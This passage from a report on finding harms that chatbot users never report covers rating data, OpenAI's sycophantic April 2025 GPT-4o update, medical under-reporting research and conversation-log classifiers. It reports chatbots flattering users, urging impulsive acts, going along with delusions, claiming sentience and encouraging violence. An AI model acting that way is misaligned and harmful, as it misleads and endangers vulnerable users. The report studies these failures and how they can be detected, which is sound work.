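4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. The quotations in these summaries are illustrative and not verbatim.

To check the model's ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare. Opus 4.5 chose the same level in 74 percent of them and came within one level in 96 percent. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard, because each scale has only four levels and the difference between mild and moderate decides whether a conversation counts as a case. To check the screening stage, the researchers ran the full process on 5,000 conversations and found that the small model would have thrown out about 12 percent of those rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

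The researchers checked their search for actualized harm least thoroughly. They adjusted their instructions until the model's output matched their own judgement on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many when they ran it over a large dataset. That is a fair argument about false alarms, but it can't be used to estimate how many real cases the classifier missed.

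Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe category, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. When the researchers included moderate cases, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some disempowerment potential, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development. Software development accounts for around 40 percent of all conversations, so the overall average is much lower than the rate for relationships and lifestyle.

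Actualized cases were even rarer. The classifier found users who had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, and actions out of line with the user's values in 0.018 percent, or about 270. It found no actualized distortion of value judgements. Sharma and colleagues treat these figures as a likely lower bound, because many people, like Anna, may never return to the chat. For an assistant that has 100 million conversations a day, 0.018 percent would be 18,000 a day.

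Anna would be hard to find with this method even if she had returned to the same chat and said she regretted the message. The scheme rates the potential for distorted action as mild when a user asks for input on a minor decision but stays in charge, and as moderate when the user does something closer to habitually handing over decisions. Her request for a single message could be rated either way. If the model rated it mild, it would not have checked for regret.

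### How users rated the same kinds of conversation

Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than others, so Sharma and colleagues could run the same classifiers on more than 500,000 of them from late 2024 to late 2025. For each type of case, they compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the share among all rated conversations.

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline for all three kinds of distortion. The share was also above the baseline where users had adopted false beliefs, since people who think an assistant has shown them the truth are likely to be grateful. It was substantially below the baseline where users had acted and there were signs of regret. The share was also low for actualized value judgements, but that result deserves little weight because the researchers found no confirmed examples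 to test the classifier on.

The low ratings for regretted actions may not reflect how users who blamed themselves rated the assistant. The summary of regretted messages mentions anger at the assistant as well as self-blame, and angry users have an obvious reason to press thumbs-down. They alone could have lowered the ratings, even if everyone who felt foolish had left a thumbs-up or no rating. The study doesn't separate the two groups. The ratings also don't cover the 50 or so instances in the summary, which came from the December sample and not from the rated conversations.

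Ratings can capture regret that a user voices in the chat, so developers should read thumbs-down conversations about personal matters with some care. But ratings miss harm that users haven't recognised, and users may even rate those conversations positively. Ratings also miss regret that comes after the user has closed the conversation.

Even when users express regret through ratings, it would be easy to overlook. If Claude's users rate 2 percent of conversations, as Google's programmers did, about five of the 270 conversations with distorted actions would have a rating. Upset users may rate more often, but even a few dozen thumbs-down among tens of thousands of ratings would not visibly change the average. Sharma and colleagues could see the pattern only because they had first sorted the conversations by content.

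The researchers acknowledge most of the comparison's other weaknesses. They looked at conversations one at a time, so they couldn't tell whether a user who was happy with one conversation came back distressed days later. They treated each rating as applying to a whole conversation, although the user may have been reacting to one good paragraph. And nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask an assistant to judge their marriage may just be generous raters. But the pattern was consistent across topics, so the high ratings don't come only from users liking relationship chats more than coding chats.

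Users also choose whether to rate a conversation, which makes trends hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after new Claude models came out. But users may also have become more willing to confide in an assistant, or different people may have started rating. Sharma and colleagues also raise the possibility that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and troubling personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. A developer could therefore see the same rise even if users came to harm no more often than before.

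### What happens when developers train on ratings

Developers also use ratings to train their models, which can make ratings less useful for detecting harm. Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta's model partly to win hearts from users. They built a second model to predict which replies would get a heart, and rewarded the chatbot for replies that this predictor scored highly. In a live test with randomly assigned users, the version with the strongest reward received 28 percent more hearts than the ordinary version. Its tone became more positive and bubbly, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When this training went too far, the chatbot kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The predictor also tended to give low scores to refusals, including proper ones, because users rarely give them hearts.

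A more serious case came in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A model like that would be quick to tell Anna to send her message.

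The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to think the reward would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so it probably made the sycophancy worse.

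Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of people. It looked at thumbs ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and how much they used the product. The results were good, and so were the automated evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers, who had talked to the model to form an impression of it, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Despite their concerns, OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

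The favourable test shouldn't have been very reassuring, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to help decide whether the training had gone well. A model that learns to please people at the moment they rate it will look improved on such a test. The expert testers were useful because they were judging something other than whether the model pleased people in the moment.

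The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added that it would treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good.

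In this episode, user feedback failed before the launch, but it was among the signals that helped expose the problem within days afterwards. OpenAI doesn't say how much feedback contributed compared with the rest of its monitoring, or whether the useful part was ratings, written complaints or something else.

Users may have been more helpful after the launch because far more of them had the new model and could compare it with the one they had used the week before. Excessive flattery is also easy to recognise, and users have little reason to blame themselves for it. But within three days, users could notice only the irritating tone. If someone quit a job or ended a friendship that weekend because ChatGPT had encouraged it, the consequences would have appeared after the company had restored the old model. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice from the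 update.

### What complaints do well

In a written complaint, unlike a rating, users can describe what happened after the conversation. Complaints can also reveal a type of harm that nobody has thought to look for. The classifiers in the Claude study could find only the distortions that the researchers had defined in advance, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it needed one. Users can report a harm without defining it, but they have to believe that the product did something wrong.

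Reading ratings and complaints works best when the harm is new, vivid and easy to blame on the product. The ChatGPT complaints that Gizmodo obtained from the FTC included reports of a sick dog and burned skin. In each case, the person could point to an instruction, what they did next, and the damage that soon followed. A few reports like these can justify an investigation.

Complaints are less useful if nobody responds to them. Of the 152 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments to OpenAI, only 11 percent received any follow-up, although most of them were satisfied with it. A developer that replies can ask what the user typed and what happened afterwards. It can then enter the same request many times and see how often the assistant gives the same dangerous instruction.

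That would be harder in Anna's case. Her draft contained no dangerous instruction, and the developer could generate it a hundred times without finding anything obviously wrong. To see the problem, the developer would have to know how she normally talks to her friend and how the friend reacted.

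## Learning from medicine how much voluntary reporting misses

Drug regulators relied on people to report harm long before AI assistants existed. Doctors, pharmacists and, in many countries, patients can report suspected adverse drug reactions (harmful and unintended effects of a medicine) to them. These schemes have the same main weakness as a developer's complaint form, because people send a report only if they already suspect the product. But medical records also cover patients who never complain, and researchers have used them to measure how much harm goes unreported.

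### How to count harms that nobody reported

Researchers begin with a defined group, such as everyone admitted to one hospital in March. They look for harm in the whole group, whether or not anyone has complained, for example by reading every patient's record. Then they check whether each harm is in the reporting system. If they find 100 harmful reactions and the system has only six of them, the under-reporting rate is 94 percent.

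That is also the median rate in Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent. Across that range, the share of reactions that are reported falls from about one in six to one in 50, so a regulator with 100 reports could not tell whether there had been 550 reactions or 5,000.

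Serious drug reactions often go unreported too. In five studies from general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95 percent for all reactions and 80 percent for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for more serious reactions was 95 percent. In another 19 studies, which each looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85 percent.

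All these underreporting rates depend on how thoroughly the researchers searched, because reactions they missed aren't counted. If the reactions that are hardest to find are also the least likely to be reported, the true rates are even higher.

### Hospital charts and incident reports

Hospitals have the same problem with injuries of every kind, from infections to surgical mistakes. Staff are supposed to file incident reports, and a careful reading of patients' charts can show how many injuries they left out. But reading every chart in full takes too long to do routinely. A trigger tool shortens the work with a list of clues, or triggers, that something may have gone wrong, such as an abnormal lab result, an order to stop a drug, or a dose of an antidote. Nurses or pharmacists skim the chart for triggers and investigate only when they find one. A physician then reviews their conclusions.

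This method doesn't depend on anyone admitting or alleging a mistake. A nurse who gives an antidote records it for the next shift, whether she blames the doctor, the patient or herself.

The best-known test of a trigger tool is *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, by Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011). They used 795 records of adults who had stayed in one of three large American hospitals in October 2004. They counted as harm any unintended physical injury that medical care had caused or contributed to, and that required more monitoring or treatment or led to death, whether or not anyone could have prevented it. Like the definitions behind the AI incident databases, theirs includes harm for which the injured person was partly at fault.

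The researchers found 393 such injuries. The trigger tool accounted for 354 of them, an automated check of discharge codes for 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reports for 4. These figures add up to 393, so either no two methods found the same injury or the researchers credited each injury to a single method. Eight injuries were in the most severe category, death, and the voluntary reports included none of them.

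At one hospital, a separate physician-led team read everything available on the same patients, including their longer-term health records. The trigger tool identified 95 percent of the patients who, according to this full review, had suffered at least one injury, while the hospital's reporting system identified none of them.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the tool, partly funded the study, and all of the researchers had ties to the institute. They chose hospitals with well-established safety programmes, which may not be typical. But this makes the shortage of reports more striking, because these hospitals had worked harder than most to encourage reporting.

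A government watchdog with no stake in the tool also found that reports miss most harm. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined the records of a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, then asked the hospitals what they knew about each injury it had found. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimates that incident reports covered 14 percent of the injuries. Staff had not thought another 61 percent were something to report, and they had not reported the remaining 25 percent even though they usually reported injuries of that kind.

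HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 patients discharged in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 injuries, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. The hospitals had missed 49 percent, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), compared with 86 percent in the earlier study. A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), treats the drop as a sign of improvement.

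The 2012 and 2025 figures are hard to compare because the first covers only incident reports, while the second counts anything hospitals captured in their "incident reporting or other surveillance systems." Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* (2025) adds that hospitals had flagged 54 percent of the captured injuries through record review and 40 percent through live monitoring of patients. Much of the apparent improvement could therefore come from hospitals actively searching for injuries, or from the 2025 figure including those searches, rather than from staff reporting more. HHS OIG also couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured another 16 percent of the injuries, so the share they missed could be as high as 65 percent.

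The reasons staff gave resemble the ways a chatbot user might explain away a bad outcome. Staff didn't consider 46 percent of the missed injuries to be harm, often because they were familiar side effects or complications. They couldn't tell another 20 percent apart from the patient's underlying disease, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* (2025). In one case in the companion memo, a hospital didn't report a gut infection to the national tracking system because staff believed the patient already had it on arrival. HHS OIG's physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

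Patients could hardly have made up for the missing reports, because hospitals had told them about only about a third of the injuries. Legal duties didn't solve the problem either. Of the 94 injuries hospitals had captured, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside body, and they reported five.

### Why clinicians and patients stay silent

In 1976 the British physician Inman proposed a list of reasons why doctors fail to report drug reactions. Later researchers called these the "seven deadly sins" and expanded the list. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) looked for these reasons in 65 studies. Ignorance appeared in 56. It includes failing to recognise a reaction, not knowing where to report it, and believing that only serious reactions need reporting. Lethargy, which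 covers procrastination and lack of time, appeared in 55. Complacency, the belief that drugs on the market must be safe, appeared in 30, and diffidence, the fear of looking foolish for reporting a suspicion, in 29.

These numbers count the studies that mentioned a reason, not the clinicians who gave it. Insecurity, the belief that nobody can be sure whether a drug caused a reaction, came up in only 22 studies, but in those studies an average of 34 percent of respondents cited it. The average for lethargy was 33 percent. None of the 65 studies described the people who didn't answer the survey, which is a weakness in research about people who don't fill in forms.

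Fewer researchers have asked patients about reporting. *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues, 2017) covers 21 studies, 15 of which examined barriers to reporting. The main barrier was that patients didn't know they could report. In seven surveys, around three-quarters of participants were unaware of the reporting scheme. Others thought that reporting was the doctor's job, struggled with the forms, or expected the problem to go away once they stopped the drug. In Uganda, some feared that their doctors would disapprove.

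Self-blame is not on this list, but that is only weak evidence that it is rare. Researchers asked people why they did or didn't report drug reactions, and someone who blames a symptom on their own bad habits doesn't think they have had a drug reaction, so they would have nothing to explain. The version of Inman's list that Al Dweik and colleagues give does include guilt, but it describes a doctor who doesn't report the damage because they feel responsible for it. That is also a kind of self-blame, and it suppresses reports even though the doctor knows about the drug's role.

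Patients who did report mostly wanted to spare others the same experience. Some wanted a reply, partly to find people who had been through the same thing. Such a reply could have helped subpostmasters when the Post Office told them nobody else had a problem with Horizon.

### What a handful of reports can reveal

Regulators keep voluntary reporting schemes even though some harms go unreported, because a few reports can expose a danger nobody was looking for. Trials before approval often include too few people to reveal a rare reaction, and a record review works best when reviewers know what to look for.

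Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, examined drugs that regulators or manufacturers took off the market between 1953 and 2013. For 71 percent of them, the best evidence available before the withdrawal was case reports, which are accounts of individual patients, including those published in medical journals and those sent to regulators. That share fell from 85 percent for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35 percent for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the latter group contains only 26 drugs. Withdrawal was often slow even after a reaction had been reported, with a median of six years between the first report and the first withdrawal, or three years for drugs launched after 1960.

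In Britain's Yellow Card scheme, a single report can lead to action. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the scheme, which began in 1964 and opened to the public in 2005. It receives around 60,000 reports in an average year, according to Cave, the MHRA's chief safety officer, in *'The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated'* (2023). The scheme also accepts reports about medical devices that use AI, as MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme* explains, but an assistant that drafts a message to a friend is not a medical device.

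MHRA's *Contribution of Yellow Cards to identifying safety issues* (2020) describes several cases in which patients could easily have blamed themselves. One woman gained weight while taking propranolol, a heart drug. She radically changed her diet before emailing the MHRA to ask whether other patients had had the same experience. Nine had. The leaflet in the box didn't mention weight gain, and the MHRA had the manufacturers add it.

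The nine earlier reports dated from 2014 to 2018, and all came from patients. The MHRA's account gives no sign that anyone had connected them before the woman wrote in. A reporting scheme can therefore hold evidence of a harm for years without anyone noticing it, and the question "has this happened to anyone else?" can be as useful as a formal complaint. Developers' support teams could search old tickets when users ask this.

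Another woman lost a lot of hair after three months on Yasmin, a contraceptive pill. Her pharmacist asked whether hair loss ran in her family, and it did. That could have been taken as the explanation, but the pharmacist encouraged her to report it anyway, since the scheme requires only a suspicion. A review found 14 similar reports, and the leaflet now lists hair loss as an uncommon side effect.

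In a third case, the patients really had made a mistake. Rivaroxaban prevents blood clots, but its larger doses work properly only with food. A hospital pharmacist reported a woman who had taken it on an empty stomach and developed a clot in her lung. The MHRA found two similar cases, including that of a man who had died of a stroke. The leaflet already said to take the tablets with a meal, but the regulator still asked the company to rearrange it to make the instruction clearer, and published a reminder for clinicians. A developer can respond in the same way when users keep misusing an assistant's advice.

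The MHRA compiled these examples to encourage reporting, so they are successes and don't show how often the scheme fails. They also depend on somebody suspecting the drug, as health professionals did in the rivaroxaban cases. Most people who use a chatbot for advice about a friend have nobody comparable to ask.

### How a reporting ratio works and when it fails

Regulators receive tens of thousands of reports a year and need a way to decide which ones to look at more closely. One method, disproportionality analysis, checks whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than of the reports for all other drugs. The numbers in this table are invented.

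| | Reports of weight gain | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Weight gain makes up 10 percent of the reports for drug X (20 out of 200) and 1 percent of the reports for other drugs (1,000 out of 100,000). Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 10. If drug X were like the others, the regulator would expect about two reports of weight gain, so the 20 it received are a signal, which means a reason to investigate.

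*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* cautions that measures like this ratio can only identify reactions that people seem to report more often than expected. The ratio doesn't prove that drug X causes weight gain, and it doesn't mean that people who take it are ten times as likely to gain weight. The regulator doesn't know how many people take the drug without any trouble. A newspaper story linking drug X to weight gain could also raise the ratio by prompting more patients to report it.

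The method can cope with many missing reports as long as the same share is missing from every number in the table. If half of the reports behind each number had never arrived, the ratio would still be 10. This is one reason a scheme that misses most reactions can still be useful.

But suppose that 18 of the 20 people who gained weight on drug X blame their diet and don't report it. That leaves two reports of weight gain out of 182 for the drug, or 1.1 percent. The ratio drops to 1.1, and the signal almost disappears. If all 20 blame their diet, the ratio is zero, and drug X looks safer than the others.

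Missing reports would distort the ratio less if people on every drug blamed their diet equally often. If nine in ten reports of weight gain were missing for every drug, the ratio would be about 11. But it would be based on only two reports of weight gain for drug X, and few regulators would act on two reports.

The same thing happens when people mistake a reaction for part of their own condition. Some pregnant women who took labetalol for high blood pressure had severe nipple pain, which pregnancy itself can cause. One of them told several health professionals about the pain, but none had heard of a link with the drug. She reported it anyway, and the MHRA found six similar cases. The timing of the pain and the changes in skin colour pointed to a known effect of labetalol on blood vessels. If these women had accepted the pain as a normal part of pregnancy, the regulator would have had no reports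 to compare.

A developer could build this kind of table with versions of its assistant in place of drugs and types of complaint in place of reactions. It might well have revealed the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update. It wouldn't reveal that a version made people like Anna more likely to lose friends if they don't complain, because the count of complaints about lost friendships would stay near zero for every version.

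### Why the 94 percent doesn't carry over to AI

A developer can't estimate total harms by multiplying its count of reported harms by 17, on the theory that only 6 percent get reported. Most of the research behind the 94 percent underreporting figure concerns health professionals who didn't report harm to someone else. Al Dweik and colleagues noted that there was no estimate of how often patients report their own reactions, let alone how often self-blame stops them.

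The AI figure could be higher or lower. A thumbs-down takes a second, while a busy doctor has to find and fill in a form. But doctors are trained to recognise side effects and have a professional duty to their patients. Chatbot users have neither the training nor the duty, and they may be embarrassed about what they asked. Even within medicine, the share of harms that voluntary reports captured ranged from 1 percent in the three hospitals that Classen and colleagues studied to 14 percent in the first HHS OIG comparison.

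Developers can still borrow the procedure. For example, one could take a random sample of users who asked for relationship advice in March and look for harm by reading each user's conversations and asking how things turned out. If it found 50 harms, it could check whether each one appeared in its ratings, support tickets or incident forms. If only one did, the under-reporting rate would be 98 percent. With so few cases, though, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 89 to almost 100 percent.

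The developer of such a project should write down what counts as harm before it starts, because hospitals with narrow definitions missed injuries that reviewers could see. It should count harms found through complaints separately from those found by its own monitoring. Otherwise, a new detector could make it look as if users had become more willing to speak up. When the developer can't confidently match a harm to a report, it should say so, as HHS OIG did with its 16 percent, and count the case as neither reported nor unreported.

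A developer could also measure whether users who blame themselves for a harm are less likely to report it, which none of the medical studies measured. After asking users what happened, it could ask those who had come to harm how they explained it, then calculate separate under-reporting rates for those who blamed themselves and those who blamed the assistant. If 5 of 25 people who blamed the assistant had complained, and none of 25 who blamed themselves had, that would be direct evidence that self-blame keeps harms out of the reports, although it wouldn't show whether the self-blame came before or after the failure to complain.

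Searching conversation logs for harm will be harder than searching hospital charts. Medically trained staff write a patient's chart, which records what happened after the treatment, often for days. A conversation log often stops before the consequences, so the developer would have to ask Anna how her friend replied.

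## Searching conversations for harms nobody reported

Suppose Anna had gone back to the assistant months later for help with a birthday message and mentioned that she once lost a friend by sounding like a lawyer. She would still think losing the friend was her own fault and wouldn't mean the remark as a complaint, but a developer could find it in the log.

### A search in six steps

1. Define the harm in terms that a reader could recognise in a transcript.
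2. Choose clues that suggest it.
3. Have a cheap model screen every conversation for the clues.
4. Have a stronger model read what is left and apply the definition.
5. Have people check a sample of the conversations that the model flagged and a sample of those it passed over.
6. Summarise the cases in groups, so that staff can learn from them without reading about individuals.

"Damaged relationships" is too vague to be a definition, because two readers would disagree about which conversations count. A workable definition for cases like Anna's is that the user followed the assistant's advice or used its words, and then describes a later loss. Blame should not be part of the definition, because a search that counts only cases where the user faults the assistant will miss the same people as the complaint form. The developer can record separately whom the user blames (the assistant, themselves,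 someone else or nobody), which would also show how common self-blame is among the cases found.

Defining what to look for in conversations takes several attempts. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They read logs and drew up 53 labels for what users and chatbots did, then reduced them to 28. Each label came with a description and examples of messages that did and didn't count. Over three rounds, the researchers labelled messages by hand, compared their labels with a language model's, and rewrote the descriptions where the two disagreed.

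The next table lists clues for a search about advice, with invented examples.

| Clue | What a user might write | What it could be instead |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | "I wish I'd never sent it" | a line from a story or a song |
| Self-blame | "my fault, I should have explained it better" | politeness, or guilt about something else |
| A return after acting on advice | "I told him what you said to say" | good news |
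| A loss | "she hasn't spoken to me since" | a loss that came before the advice |

The screening model should pass on any conversation it is unsure about, because later steps can't recover one that it discards. Hospital trigger tools and the Claude disempowerment study similarly split the work between screening and later steps. Searching for fixed phrases would take less computing, but people don't always use the expected words. Moore and colleagues give the example of euphemisms for suicide.

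The stronger model should quote the words that support its decision so a person can check it quickly. In the 19-user study, the model explained its reasoning, quoted the message and gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers usually counted scores of 7 or more but required a 9 for labels about self-harm and violence. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases.

### How Clio groups and summarises conversations

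Anthropic's tool for the last step is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which produced the summary of regretted messages in the disempowerment study. A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a final model removes any description that still contains private information.

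In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio put 94 percent in the right category. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so money is hardly an obstacle. But sorting conversations by topic is much easier than recognising which ones led to harm.

If Clio sorted by topic, Anna's original request would be grouped with thousands of harmless requests for help with a message. To find regret, the developer has to sort by something else, such as what users say happened after they followed the advice. The developer could also group only the conversations that a classifier has already flagged, as the disempowerment study did. But the minimum group size can still hide a rare harm. If the minimum is 50 and the search finds 30 people who lost a friend, they will appear only as part of a broader group, or not at all.

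Anthropic relaxes these protections when it looks for misuse. It drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe how Anthropic used this approach to find networks of automated spam accounts and people reselling access to Claude. Anthropic could use the same tools to look for users whom Claude had harmed.

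### Why most flags are false

Suppose a developer searches 1,000,000 conversations, and 500 of them contain the harm it has defined. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90 percent, so it flags 450 of the 500 real cases. Its specificity is 99 percent, so it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,500 conversations, or 9,995. Only 450 of the 10,445 flagged conversations contain the harm, so the positive predictive value is about 4 percent despite the high specificity.

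A second screening stage helps a great deal. Suppose a stronger model reads all 10,445 flagged conversations, keeps 90 percent of the real cases and rejects 95 percent of the false alarms.

| | Flags | Real cases | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first classifier | 10,445 | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| After the second | 905 | 405 | 500 | 45% |

People could then read all 905. However, the second model would discard another 45 real cases, bringing the total missed to 95. These figures also depend on the second model not repeating the first one's mistakes. If both misclassify song lyrics as confessions, most of those false alarms will remain. It helps to use a different model for the second check, or to give it the whole conversation if the first model had only an extract.

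Moore and colleagues had people carry out the second stage for their most sensitive labels. Two researchers read every message the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages about suicide or self-harm, but only 82 of 133 about violence.

The number of flags is also a poor guide to whether harm is increasing. If the number of real cases in the example doubled to 1,000, the classifier would flag 10,890 conversations, 4 percent more than before. If harm stayed the same but specificity fell from 99 to 98.9 percent, perhaps because the classifier misclassified a new slang phrase, flags would rise by about 1,000. A developer tracking only flags would therefore see a larger increase from the classifier's errors than from a doubling of harm.

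Missed cases are harder to check than false alarms. In the example, the first classifier misses 50 cases among 989,555 unflagged conversations, or about one in 20,000. Someone who read 1,000 of these conversations at random would have only a 5 percent chance of finding a missed case. A random check can therefore reveal that a classifier misses a common harm, but it is much less useful for a rare one.

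One solution is to test the classifier on cases that the developer already knows about from complaints or interviews. Another is to compare two detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning conversations were, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged that group. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. One exception was a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes, where the classifiers had flagged only 31 percent of conversations. The classifiers had also wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. A developer could use the same method to find groups where many users describe losses but the harm classifier detects little, though it won't reveal cases that both detectors miss.

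### What developers have published

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates from a search of ChatGPT conversations. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, 0.07 percent of users in a given week showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15 percent expressed suicidal intent. These percentages represent millions of people.

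EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's caution that such conversations are rare and hard to detect and measure. The base-rate example shows why rare cases are hard to detect. If 0.15 percent of users belong in a category and a single classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, false alarms will outnumber real cases by more than six to one. The categories also describe the user's state of mind rather than ChatGPT's effect on it. Someone can be suicidal for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and Anna would not fall into any of the three categories.

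In 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research institutions designed their own studies using Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude conversations, and METR, which evaluates AI models, received results from about 250,000 sessions with the coding tool Claude Code. The conversations came from April and May, and Anthropic reviewed every group summary by hand before sharing it. An outside team could use this arrangement to search for self-blame using its own definition instead of the developer's. But the pilot left out business customers, so it couldn't have found an employee who took the blame at work for an assistant's mistake.

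Other companies have similar tools but have published less about how they work. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) chose Clio for their privacy tests in *CLIOPATRA* partly because other systems lacked necessary documentation, such as the instructions given to the models. Without those instructions, an outsider can't tell what a company counted as harm.

### Logs and posts from people who say they were harmed

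Researchers without access to a company's logs can ask users for their own. Moore and colleagues collected logs through a survey, referrals from journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The 19 sets of logs contain 391,562 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages, and chatbots implied or claimed that they were sentient in 21.2 percent of theirs. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long.

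These logs show in detail how a chatbot can go along with a delusion, sometimes over thousands of messages. They can't show how often this happens, because everyone in the sample had reported harm and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Without a comparison group, they also can't show whether the chatbot caused the delusions. One participant supplied 31 percent of the messages, so any percentage calculated across all messages depends heavily on that person's conversations.

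The labels are also less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. Three people judged whether a given label fit each of 280 randomly chosen messages. The model applied the label to 49 of them, and most of the judges agreed in 19 cases (39 percent). Those 19 were 76 percent of the 25 cases that the judges had identified. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to check.

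One alarming result is that when users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases (one passage in the paper gives 17 percent). The researchers had confirmed the users' violent messages by hand, but only the model judged the chatbots' replies. When people checked ten messages that the model had labelled as encouraging violence, they agreed with the label on three. The model may be more accurate on replies to violent messages, where real encouragement is likely to be more common, but the true share could be well below a third.

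None of the 28 labels covers regret or self-blame, though the logs may well contain both. One participant told a chatbot "that is your fault" but added that a true friend wouldn't leave after one fight. People who forgive a chatbot may be as unlikely to complain as people who blame themselves.

People close to the user can describe damage that the user leaves out. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports to the Human Line Project, 95 from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Social isolation appeared in 57 percent of all reports, but its rate was 54 percentage points higher in reports from other people than in those from the affected people. The rate of relationship breakdown was 29 points higher. Reports from other people may describe more severe cases, and the form for them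 asked directly about isolation. But someone who has lost touch with reality may also notice the harm later than the people around them do. Morrin and colleagues did not record whom anyone blamed, and because people chose to send these reports, the percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general.

Public forums offer much larger samples. For *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 screenshots that 10,149 users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit. They sorted the chatbot's behaviour into categories such as harassment and misinformation, and judged whether the chatbot had started the harm or gone along with it. Screenshots preserve the chatbot's exact words, which users may not remember accurately. But users chose which moments to share, and they are probably more likely to post an outrageous reply than a polite draft like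 Anna's.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, searched more broadly, covering 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. A model assigned each problem to one of seven categories from a US government framework for managing AI risks, and it matched human judgements on 87 percent of 200 test items. The most common category was unreliable performance. Neither forum study recorded whom the user blamed, and none of the seven categories is for problems that users describe as their own failure, such as "I worded it badly".

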